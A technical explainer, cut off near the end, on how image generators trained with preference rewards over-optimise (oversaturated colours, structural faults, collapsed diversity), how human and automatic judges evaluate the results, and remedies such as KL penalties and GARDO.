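Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on people's comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the objective that Su and colleagues give for reinforcement learning, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The generator that maximises this objective produces each image with probability

p(x | c) = p_ref(x | c)·e^(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

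where p_ref is the original generator's probability and Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β·log(p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)) + β·log Z(c)

The last term is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. For a winner x_w and a loser x_l, the loss becomes

−log sigmoid(β·[log(p(x_w | c)/p_ref(x_w | c)) − log(p(x_l | c)/p_ref(x_l | c))])

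Diffusion-DPO uses the generator itself as the scorer, and an image's score depends on how much more likely training has made the generator to produce it. That probability is difficult to calculate for a diffusion model, so the method uses the denoising error instead. It adds noise to both images in a pair and trains the generator to reduce its error, relative to the original generator's, more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. The loss can also fall when the error rises for both images, as long as it rises more for the rejected one.

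DPO is simpler to run because it needs no scorer and, with a fixed set of pairs, no new images during training. But if the generator starts adding garbled lettering that appears in none of the pairs, nothing in the training data will correct it. Krea reduced this problem by including images from its current generator in most of its pairs. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO clearly outperformed a DPO method for flow models, even when that method generated new images during training.

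DPO can still over-optimise, because the generator can learn the wrong features from the pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller language models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

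## How images change when the score is pushed too far

Over-optimisation appeared as soon as researchers began training image generators on scores. Hong, Kao and colleagues note in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Clark, Vicol and colleagues, who developed DRaFT, found their generators sometimes lost diversity and fell into visual patterns particular to the reward. Black, Janner and colleagues stopped their DDPO runs early to avoid the problem. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues object that early stopping relies on a person inspecting the images, which is hard to do at scale, and they also try to explain what goes wrong.

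### An early explanation

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score, with 45 animal names as prompts, and checked the images with a second scorer, ImageReward. They plotted the two scores against each other to compare how much each method's ImageReward score rose for the same gain in aesthetic score. Their own method did better on this test than DDPO and AlignProp, which passes gradients through the scorer as DRaFT does. DDPO did worse when it updated the generator 100 times per round instead of twice, although its training score rose faster. When all the methods had reached an aesthetic score of about 7, the animals from DDPO and AlignProp had much the same style, background and sunlight.

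Zhang and colleagues give two explanations for over-optimisation. The reward depends only on the finished image, while the generator works through many denoising steps, so training can overfit to the final score. Models trained with reinforcement learning also tend to be overly influenced by early training, a tendency called primacy bias. The team studied this bias in their method's "critic", a small network that estimates a reward for each intermediate image. Periodically resetting the critic's active neurons reduced over-optimisation, while resetting its inactive ones made it worse.

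But the critic is part of their own method, so its neurons can't explain the failures of DDPO or AlignProp. Neither part of the explanation covers where the wrong scores come from, and a generator would have nothing to exploit in a scorer that agreed with people about every image.

### Four training rewards compared

Hong and colleagues looked at the rewards instead. They trained Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used four rewards:

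- HPS, a scorer trained on human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. The team tracked the images using eight measures, including the rewards themselves, an aesthetic score and DeQA, which rates image quality.

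| Training reward | What rose | What fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colours, poorly placed objects |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
| ORM | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects |
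| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, moderately | No marked fall | Still over-saturated and unrealistic |

The table describes the smaller model. The curves for the HPS run stop at step 1,200 because its measures began to collapse soon after. PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (another test of whether the image matches the prompt) did not rise consistently under any reward.

Optimising for each of the four rewards also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues tested the rewards on 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one clean image and one that people had marked as flawed, both for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and the aesthetic scorer did so in only 42%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM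 in 149.

The paper calls this a blind spot common to current rewards, which slightly overstates the problem. ImageReward reached 68% and UnifiedReward 65% with ties counted as half, both well above chance. Hong and colleagues did not train on either, and doing so might have produced fewer of these faults.

The same test shows why combining rewards only partly helped. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the clean image scored 0.227 on HPS and the flawed one 0.290, while Grounding DINO gave both 0.9. The flawed image therefore has the higher combined score with any positive weights. A second reward can correct the first only on qualities that the second one measures. Grounding DINO detects missing objects, so the combination helped keep images matched to the prompt, but it did not prevent the bent rackets. Hong and colleagues also found that the combined run still tended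 to favour raising HPS, which accounts for the garish colours.

GPT-4o judged the finished generators on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge, such as one asking for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. Its marks make the results harder to interpret. The figures for the larger model come from Hong and colleagues' supplement.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B | Aesthetics, 7B |
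|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.379 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.440 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.506 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.676 |

Every reward improved realism on the small model, probably because its original images were so poor that almost any push towards recognisable objects or pleasing pictures helped. The larger model's images were better to begin with, and training on HPS made them less realistic even as GPT-4o's aesthetic score rose. The effect of a reward on realism can therefore depend on how good the generator already is. The combined reward avoided the loss of realism, but adding a third reward that penalises artifacts raised realism much further, to 0.647.

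Janus-Pro doesn't remove noise step by step, so these faults can't have come from the mismatch between final rewards and denoising steps that Zhang and colleagues described. That mismatch may still make such faults worse in diffusion models.

### When every portrait has the same face

A reward model scores one image at a time, so its score can't depend on whether the next image shows the same face. Training therefore favours repeating whatever scores best. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the ideal generator weights each image's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the image's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two faces were equally likely at first and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal generator draws the higher-scoring face 2.7 times as often as the other. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so the other face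 almost never appears.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this narrowing preference mode collapse. Chen and colleagues, who presented the work at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, built a test for it called DivGenBench. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

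- Faces. The prompts ask for portraits that differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the measure is the average similarity between all pairs of vectors. Lower is better.
- Style. The prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated picture, the test finds the most similar real painting in a large collection. It estimates what share of the collection the generator would reach with unlimited pictures, then divides by the share that a separate set of real paintings would reach.
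- Layout. The generator makes several images of, say, three boats. A detector draws a box around each boat, and the measure is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes in different images.
- Tone. The measure adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

The team trained FLUX.1-dev on the scorer HPS-v2.1 using two adaptations of GRPO to image generators, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, for 300 steps each.

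| Measure | Original | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.664 | 1.703 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 |
| Coverage of styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 |
| Range of tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 |

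Under Flow-GRPO, the model lost three quarters of its coverage of styles and more than half of its range of tone. A team that watched only ImageReward and PickScore would have seen almost no change, since both stayed within about 2% of their starting values. The team could have noticed a problem from other scores, as GenEval fell by about a fifth, CLIP from 0.315 to 0.283 and the aesthetic score from 6.42 to 5.89, but none of these scores tracks diversity.

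The images are consistent with the measurements, as the trained generators produced nearly identical faces for different descriptions and kept the same look even when a prompt asked for dark lighting or black and white. In a user study, 20 people chose which of five generators best delivered the requested variety. For tone, they picked the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time and the Flow-GRPO version 7.7% of the time.

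DivGenBench mostly measures whether a generator can produce different things when asked, because only the layout test compares images made from the same prompt. A low style score may therefore mean that the generator ignores the word "Baroque", not that it repeats itself for one prompt. Miscounting also inflates the layout measure. If one image shows three boats and another shows five, the two extra bounding boxes have no match, so the overlap falls and the measured variety rises.

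Adding CLIP as a second reward reduced the damage but did not remove it. Flow-GRPO's GenEval score recovered to 0.636, and its coverage of styles recovered to 0.133, still below the original 0.179. CLIP measures how well an image matches the text, so it can penalise a glossy portrait when the prompt asks for a Cubist one, but it does not directly reward drawing a different face each time.

### Following a run with a "gold" score

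The 2022 language-model experiment could plot true quality because it defined one fixed scorer as the truth. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, adapted the idea to images. Their gold score combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divide each by the original generator's value and take the average:

gold = ⅓·(HPSv2/HPSv2₀ + ImageReward/ImageReward₀ + UnifiedReward/UnifiedReward₀)

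The original generator therefore has a gold score of 1. Three of the training rewards below were used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, and two to train FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO. None of the runs had a KL penalty, a common safeguard against over-optimisation.

| Generator | Training reward | Reward before and after | Steps | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | GenEval | 0.63 to 0.94 | 1,860 | 0.84 |
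| Stable Diffusion | Accuracy of text in the image | 0.58 to 0.94 | 480 | 0.88 |
| Stable Diffusion | PickScore | 21.5 to 23.1 | 1,020 | 1.16 |
| FLUX | GenEval | 0.63 to 0.80 | 1,260 | 0.88 |
| FLUX | Accuracy of text in the image | 0.60 to 0.90 | 540 | 0.96 |

For text and GenEval, the gold score fell while the reward rose, and the pictures got visibly worse. In the Stable Diffusion text run, lettering took up more and more of each image until the scene almost disappeared. The FLUX images developed horizontal and vertical stripes.

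Wang and colleagues found that the PickScore run produced nearly identical faces from one random seed to the next and bodies with distorted proportions. They call the results impractical for real use. The gold score still rose by 16%, because its three parts are also learned scorers and share some of PickScore's errors. HPSv2 and PickScore are built on the same network, CLIP.

A simple model shows how much shared errors can hide. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality, an error that both scorers share and an error of its own:

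proxy = quality + shared error + own error₁

gold = quality + shared error + own error₂

If all of these terms are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, choosing images whose proxy score is 3 points above average raises the gold score by 2 points on average and true quality by only 1. The gold score excludes the proxy's own error but still includes the error the two scores share. If the shared error had three times the variance of each other term, the same selection would raise quality by 0.6 points and the gold score by 2.4.

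The gold score is more informative when it differs in kind from the reward. If the reward is a program that reads the lettering in an image, it doesn't favour glossy skin, so learned preference scores can show what happened to the rest of the picture. They are much less useful when the reward is another learned preference score.

Averaging ratios creates another problem because the zero point of a preference score is arbitrary. ImageReward rose from 1.06 to 1.40 in the PickScore run, a gain of 32%. If its developers had added 10 to every score, the same change would be a gain of 3%. ImageReward contributes about two thirds of the reported 16% gain, and that share depends more on its scale than on the images.

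### Preference pairs chosen by a scorer

Teams that train on pairs with DPO often use a reward model to choose the pairs. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects inpainting, where a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. For each masked image and prompt, they generated 16 candidates, scored them with one reward model, and used the highest-scoring candidate as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser. They did this with nine reward models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and had GPT-4 mark the results out of 100 for appearance, structure and match to the prompt.

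When the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 images form a DPO pair, both are chosen partly because of the scorer's errors. In the earlier best-of-16 example, error raised the winner's score as much as quality did, and it lowers the loser's score in the same way. Random errors partly cancel over many pairs. But if the scorer rates bright pictures too highly, the winner will be brighter in most pairs, and DPO will train the generator for brightness along with quality.

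The experiments with HPSv2 fit this account. As Yuan and colleagues generated more candidates or trained on more pairs, the aesthetic score, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore all improved, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. They tuned the settings separately for each scorer, and the learning rate on BrushNet was 100 times as high with HPSv2 as with PickScore, so the higher rate may explain part of the fall.

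In side-by-side comparisons, training on pairs chosen by HPSv2 led to bright lighting, crowded compositions and vivid colours, while training on pairs chosen by PickScore led to dimmer, plainer and more muted images. For BrushNet, the colour score given by GPT-4 was 81.3 after training with HPSv2 and 70.6 with PickScore. For FLUX.1 Fill, the gap was only about one point.

Whether a scorer's bias does harm depends on how the generator's images look before training. HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vivid images glaring, but it made FLUX.1 Fill's plain images more attractive. With the same training settings for every scorer, training on PickScore's pairs raised BrushNet's score on one benchmark from 79.4 to 82.7, while training on HPSv2's pairs raised it only to 79.9. FLUX.1 Fill scored slightly higher with HPSv2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2), although a gap that small could be chance.

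To find the source of these preferences, the researchers had GPT-4 score 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. In HPDv2, which was used to train HPSv2, the images people preferred scored 4.1 points higher for colour and 3.6 higher for composition than the ones they rejected. In Pick-a-Pic, which was used to train PickScore, the differences were −0.2 and 0.2. This explains why HPSv2 favours colourful images, but not why PickScore favours dim ones, since the Pick-a-Pic pairs show almost no preference either way. The preference in HPDv2 isn't necessarily a mistake. People may well have liked the more colourful of two ordinary pictures, and the error begins when training extends that preference to colours no annotator saw.

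Averaging the nine scorers' rankings gave steadier results than any one of them, but the ensemble still had the biases its members share. When rank averaging was replaced with two methods that adjust for the scorers' different scales, most of the public scores for FLUX.1 Fill fell or barely moved, while GPT-4's mark rose from 87.6 to about 88.5. GPT-4 is also a learned judge, and it agreed with volunteers on 86% of 500 pairs, only slightly more than HPSv2's 82%. A disagreement between the two is therefore a reason to look at the pictures, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 is right.

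### Causes and their signs

These failures have four main causes, and one run can suffer from several at once.

| Cause | What the curves show | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|
| A bias in the scorer | The score climbs, and so does a simple property such as average saturation. Scorers trained on similar labels climb too | The same colours, gloss or lighting whatever the prompt |
| A quality nobody measured | Every score the team records looks healthy, or a measure outside the reward sinks | Extra limbs, merged objects, one face for many people |
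| Images outside the scorer's experience | The score climbs for a long time, then several other measures drop together | Textures and shapes unlike anything the original generator made |
| Amplified noise | Raw scores within a group lie close together, but the updates stay large | Grain, stripes, darkening, bare layouts |

A bias in the reward model pushes images in the same direction for every prompt and random seed. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that such a bias caused much of the mode collapse they observed. HPS-v2.1 gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture made from a prompt for a minimalist image, and adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score. When they corrected for this bias and reran DanceGRPO, GenEval rose from 0.522 to 0.641 and coverage of styles from 0.130 to 0.205, higher than in the original generator. But the HPS-v2.1 score reached only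 0.319 instead of 0.361, so part of the recovery may come from optimising the old score less.

A decline in a quality that no score measures is harder to notice because the curves may not show it. Sometimes a related measure reveals the problem. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* describes a run trained only on CLIP. By step 300, CLIP had risen by 6.6% and HP, the score for appeal, had fallen by 1.0%. Over the next 100 steps, CLIP gained only another 0.7 percentage points, while HP lost 3.4. When a reward has almost stopped rising and another measure is falling faster, the run has clearly gone on too long. Many scorers miss faults such as a sixth finger, so these may be visible only in the pictures.

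The evidence about unfamiliar images is weaker, because none of these experiments isolated that cause. In Hong and colleagues' HPS run, many measures collapsed soon after step 1,200, apparently because the generator had left the range of images its scorer was trained on. HPSv3 gave the worse of two posters from newer generators the higher score, which shows that rankings can even reverse outside that range. Generators probably leave it sooner on some prompts than on others. The Pareto paper scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores differed widely between prompts. It attributes over-optimisation to losses of the form C − r(x), which set the same target C for every prompt. But C disappears from the gradient, so the shared target can't be the cause. The problem is that the loss keeps pushing the score up after the generator has made the best picture that a plain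 prompt, such as one for a white cup, allows. The most direct test is to have people compare fresh images from the current generator and check whether the scorer's rankings still match theirs.

Amplified noise comes partly from the training method. GRPO can turn tiny score differences into large rewards, and Wang and colleagues found a second amplifier in the clipping that should limit each update. Clipping depends on the ratio ρ between a denoising step's new and old probabilities. In a flow model, the average of log ρ is

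−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δ)

where Δμ is the change in the predicted next image, σ the strength of the added noise and Δ the step size. This is always negative, so ρ tends to stay below 1 and steps from high-scoring pictures rarely reach the upper limit. In Flow-GRPO's run, none did. The size of the updates also varied about twentyfold between denoising steps.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* shows that the trained generator settled on a bare layout in the early steps, such as a dog and a table with nothing around them, and left visible noise in the last steps that the original generator would have removed. When Wang and colleagues corrected the clipping and evened out the updates, the Stable Diffusion text run reached almost the same text accuracy, 0.93 instead of 0.94, with a gold score of 0.99 instead of 0.88. Most of the measured damage in that run was therefore not necessary for accurate text. A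 practitioner can check for one-sided clipping by counting how often each limit applies. The fault is present if updates from low-scoring pictures reach their limit and updates from high-scoring pictures never do.

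## Finding out whether people prefer the result

The most direct way to check a reward-trained generator is to show people two unlabelled images, one from before the training and one from after, and ask which they prefer. Several teams have done this, and their results range from clear gains to clear losses.

### Qwen's arena ratings

Qwen-Image-2.0-RL is one of the better examples of a gain in user preference. Xu, Gao and colleagues tested the generator before and after reinforcement learning in blind user votes on a text-to-image arena, where its rating rose from 1115 to 1193. On a similar arena for editing existing images, its rating rose from 1256 to 1349.

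These Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of Δ points gives an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The gain of 78 points therefore corresponds to winning about 61% of votes against the earlier version, and the gain of 93 points to about 63%. These win rates are indirect, because the ratings also depend on votes against other models.

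The text-to-image rating rose in all eight arena categories, with the largest gains in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91). Xu, Gao and colleagues give no vote counts or margins of error. The final generator was also trained to copy two specialised versions, one for new images and one for editing, so the gains reflect the whole procedure and not just the reward models.

The team also reports a rise from 55.23 to 57.84 out of 100 on Qwen-Image-Bench. Q-Judger, a model trained on more than 130,000 image-prompt pairs labelled by 80 professional artists, scores the images. The 2.61-point gain doesn't show what share of people prefer the new images, and Q-Judger may share some of the reward models' errors. The benchmark does differ from the reward, though. Of its five areas, aesthetics rose least (by 1.57 points), although the team rewarded it directly, and creative generation rose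 most (by 6.72).

### Other human comparisons

As early as 2023, Xu and colleagues found evidence that people can prefer reward-trained images, after using ImageReward to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. People ranked the results for 466 prompts from real users and 90 deliberately difficult ones. The generator trained with ReFL beat the original in 58.8% of comparisons on the first set and 58.5% on the second.

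The same study included RAFT, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes the generator on its own highest-scoring images. On users' prompts, its win rate against the original was 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Both methods used the same reward model, so the result depended heavily on how and for how long the training used the score. The judges may not have been independent, because the comparison followed the procedure of an earlier test in which the paper's authors did the ranking.

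The blind test of Z-Reward by Jin and colleagues showed a larger gain. The trained generator led by 41.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. This lead equals a win rate of about 71% if ties count as half.

In other studies, people liked the images less after training. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), experts compared Stable Diffusion 3 with versions trained by Flow-GRPO. Training on PickScore raised that score from 21.70 to 22.82, but the experts judged image quality to be lower. Training for legible text raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91 but made the images worse in quality and aesthetics.

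The researchers also trained a version with PickScore while repeatedly correcting the scorer during the run. It ended with almost the same PickScore as the Flow-GRPO version (22.78), yet the experts preferred its image quality in 70.0% of comparisons. So two generators can have nearly equal scores and still differ in ways that people readily see. The precision of these results is unclear because the main text counts 12,000 judgements across ten comparisons, while the appendix describes three experts per question and only 300 judgements.

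*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training FLUX.1-dev with the same scorer, HPSv2.1. Five annotators rated the images for each of 500 prompts on a four-level scale, from "fail" to "excellent". The last three columns give the share of "excellent" ratings.

| Version | HPSv2.1 score | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
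|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.289 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |
| SRPO, the team's method | 0.289 | 38.9% | 40.5% | 29.4% |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO all raised the score but received fewer "excellent" ratings overall than the original model. SRPO left the score unchanged and received more than five times as many "excellent" ratings as the original. SRPO scores each image against two descriptions, one with a wanted quality, such as realism, and one with an unwanted quality, and rewards the difference. This gives it an advantage when annotators judge realism. The share of "excellent" ratings also doesn't show improvements lower on the scale, such as from "fail" to "pass".

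For GRPO-Guard, Wang and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of samples from generators trained with and without the corrected clipping, on the GenEval and text tasks. People clearly preferred the corrected version for image quality and overall. Both generators had gone through reward training, so the study supports the correction but doesn't establish that either was better than the original generator before that training.

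### Automatic judges as a substitute

Many teams use automatic judges because human votes are slow to collect, but the choice of judge can change the result. Bhatnagar compared best-of-16 with a reward-trained generator, and the trained generator came out ahead in human votes. Its lead was about twice as large when the judge was an object detector similar to the training reward, and there was no difference when the judge was a vision-language model.

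The two judge models that Ban and colleagues used also gave different results. For the final FLUX.2-dev, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a win rate of 66.0% against the original and GPT-5.4 gave 57.2%, while the Arena ratings imply about 60%. For Ideogram 4, Gemini gave 55.3% and GPT-5.4 gave 62.3%, while the ratings imply about 53%. Only Gemini's win rates match the Arena ratings in showing a larger improvement for FLUX.2-dev than for Ideogram 4. The judge and Arena comparisons used different prompts, which may account for some of the gap.

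### What votes miss

People often vote within seconds, as the HPDv3 annotators did, and a quick look can miss a fused finger or a misspelt sign. Suppose a trained generator wins 62% of votes when voters notice no defect in its image, but 15% of its images have a small defect that would make anyone who noticed it choose the other image. If one voter in five notices, the overall win rate is 60.1%. If everyone inspects the images closely, it is 52.7%, and most of the apparent gain over 50% disappears.

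Voters can also overlook a missing object if the picture is attractive. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a scorer built only from votes, Gemini judged the images' aesthetics to be as good or better, but the win rate for following the prompt fell below 50% and kept falling. They argue that votes contain little information about such omissions.

Like a reward model's score, a vote on single images can't reveal sameness. To detect it, people have to see sets of images.

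An average can also hide groups with different tastes. If 60% of users choose the new version 80% of the time and the other 40% choose it only 30% of the time, it wins 60% of all votes even though the second group usually prefers the old one. Results by category, such as Qwen's, show whether the gain holds across subjects, but not whether it holds across groups of users.

### When one site supplies both the training votes and the verdict

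Ban and colleagues trained their scorer on votes from Arena, took their training prompts from there too, and then had Arena's users judge the generators. The later votes were on new images, so the scorer could not have memorised those votes. The higher ratings are good evidence that Arena's voters prefer the new images.

The circularity comes from habits that the earlier and later voters share. If people on the site tend to pick the brighter image at first glance, the scorer learns to favour brightness, the generator produces brighter images and the next voters reward them. If 20 of FLUX.2-dev's 69 points came from such habits, the remaining 49 would correspond to a win rate of 57% instead of 60% in a product whose users don't share them. The Arena votes alone can't show how many of the points come from these habits.

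Sampling error adds uncertainty. If the published margins are independent 95% intervals, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 ± 19 points, equivalent to winning between 57% and 62% of votes, and Ideogram 4 gained 19.5 ± 14 points, equivalent to winning between 51% and 55%.

The versions trained with PickScore offer a partial check, because PickScore was trained on data from users of a different app. With Gemini as the judge, the final version trained with Arena's scorer came slightly ahead of the PickScore version. With GPT-5.4, the PickScore version was ahead, with a win rate of 62.3% against the original, compared with 57.2% for the Arena version. Whether Arena's votes give an advantage therefore depends on the judge, and Ban and colleagues report no human votes on the PickScore version. A better test would enter both versions on Arena and on an unrelated site. If the Arena-trained version led only on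 Arena, its advantage would probably come from patterns specific to Arena's votes.

Qwen's result is less circular, because its reward models learned from the team's own annotators and arena users gave the verdict.

### A sound human check

Bhatnagar's study is a useful model for much of the following procedure.

1. Fix the main question, the number of votes and the analysis in advance. Bhatnagar recorded the plan for the main automatic test in a time-stamped file before generating any test images. The first human check came after that test's result, so he reports it as exploratory.
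2. Use fresh prompts that played no part in training the scorer, training the generator or choosing a saved version. Most should come from the product's real users, with some from elsewhere.
3. Generate one image per prompt from each version, with the same settings and no hand-picking. Hide which version made each image, randomise the order and allow ties. Bhatnagar's three labellers were not authors and did not know the study's hypotheses.
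4. Ask for an overall preference first. Then have people inspect the images at full size and answer separate questions about defects and about anything missing from the prompt or added to it. The experts' mixed verdict on PickScore training would have disappeared in a single overall vote.
5. Show sets of, say, eight images for the same prompt and ask which set has more variety while still fitting the request. Calculate a diversity measure as well, such as the similarity of faces.
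6. Test several saved versions, including an early one. In the Flow-GRPO experiments of *DiT-Reward* (2026), visible artifacts appeared around step 1,020 with two different reward models, and the DiT-Reward score kept rising after outside scores had peaked.
7. Break the results down by voter and by subject, to find groups that prefer the old version.

Choosing the best of several versions creates its own bias. If five versions are all as good as the original and each gets 800 separate votes, the highest win rate among them will be about 52% on average. The team should therefore choose a version with one set of prompts and confirm the result with another.

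### How many votes are enough

Suppose the new version's true win rate is p and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The number of independent votes it needs is approximately

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.55, this is (0.98 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780 votes.

| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
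|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

About 385 votes give a 95% margin of error of 5 points, but a team with that many votes would miss a true win rate of 55% about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 780 votes. At ten seconds each, those take a little over two hours of labour, although the separate questions about defects take longer. With 100 votes, the true win rate has to be about 64% for an 80% chance of detection, so a team can detect a large improvement or serious damage but will usually miss a modest change.

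These figures assume that every vote is on a different pair and that no few voters dominate the results. Several votes on one pair are worth less because people tend to agree about it. If votes are split about evenly overall, the correlation ρ between two people's votes on the same pair is twice their rate of agreement minus 1. ImageReward's 65.3% agreement gives ρ = 0.31. With m votes per pair, the total has to grow by a factor of

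1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Collecting five votes per pair would raise the number of votes needed from 780 to about 1,740, spread over roughly 350 pairs. Since new images cost little compared with people's time, a team that wants to measure the overall win rate should usually collect one vote on each of many pairs. Repeated votes are more useful for finding out which images people disagree about.

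## Limiting over-optimisation

Human checks can show that training has gone too far, but the team still needs a way to preserve the useful gains. It can keep the generator close to its starting point, change the reward, train only some of the denoising steps, reward variety or retrain the reward model.

### Staying near the starting model

The easiest remedy is early stopping. The team saves the generator at intervals and keeps a version from before the quality fell. The team loses any real improvement that later training would have brought, and it needs a measure other than the reward to choose the version.

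The KL penalty works throughout training instead. In a flow model, it compares the direction v that the current generator predicts for a noisy picture with the direction v_ref that the original generator would have predicted. Xu, Gao and colleagues give the penalty for DiffusionNFT as

‖v − v_ref‖²

averaged over pictures and noise levels, and training multiplies it by a strength β. Only the size of the change matters. Removing a sixth finger costs as much as an equally large shift towards glossy skin, so the penalty holds back real improvements along with exploits.

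In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) show how much the penalty can slow learning. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right number of objects, from one to nine. After 2,000 steps, accuracy had risen from 28% to 77% without a penalty, but only to 56% with β = 0.01 and to 41% with β = 0.04. Chen and colleagues add that developers have to find a suitable β by trial and error.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that the penalty mainly delays the damage from over-optimisation. When their runs with and without a penalty reached similar rewards, the images had similar faults. They judged this by eye and give no scores for the paired runs.

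He and colleagues trained the same generator with DiffusionNFT, using GenEval as the reward, and evaluated the images with scorers that were not part of that reward. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured with the image-recognition network DINOv3.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
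| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 0.62 | 21.85 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 1.14 | 22.54 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 0.89 | 21.96 | 13.70 |

Between steps 400 and 1,200 of the penalised run, GenEval rose and every other measure fell, as Liang, Zhang and Yang would expect. By the end, PickScore and diversity had fallen about 80% as far as they did without a penalty. But HPSv3 was still above its starting value, whereas it fell by 4 points in the unpenalised run. The penalty therefore delayed some of the damage and prevented some, although the comparison is inexact because the two GenEval scores, 0.90 and 0.94, differ slightly.

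Training on pairs can also move a generator too far. DPO widens the gap in likelihood between the preferred and the rejected image, and Lee and colleagues found that Krea 2 often widened it by becoming less likely to produce either image. The generator drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained artifacts appeared late in training. Krea reduced the drift with an extra loss and a modified DPO formula, which it describes only in outline.

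### Penalising only suspicious images

He and colleagues argue that only images with misleadingly high rewards need a penalty. Their method, GARDO, looks for these images by comparing the reward with two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. For each scorer, it calculates w, the share of the batch that an image beats, and then takes the difference:

U = w(reward) − average of w(other scorers)

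Suppose a picture of a shop sign beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward. Its U is 0.95 minus the average of the other two scores, 0.25, which gives 0.70, so GARDO is likely to penalise it. GARDO initially penalises the 10% of images with the highest U. It raises that share by a tenth when the average U exceeds its highest value in the last 20 rounds, and cuts it by a tenth when the average falls below its lowest value in those rounds.

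GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator after at most 100 updates, or sooner if the two differ too much. Otherwise, the penalty could grow until it blocked further progress. The table shows the results with GRPO.

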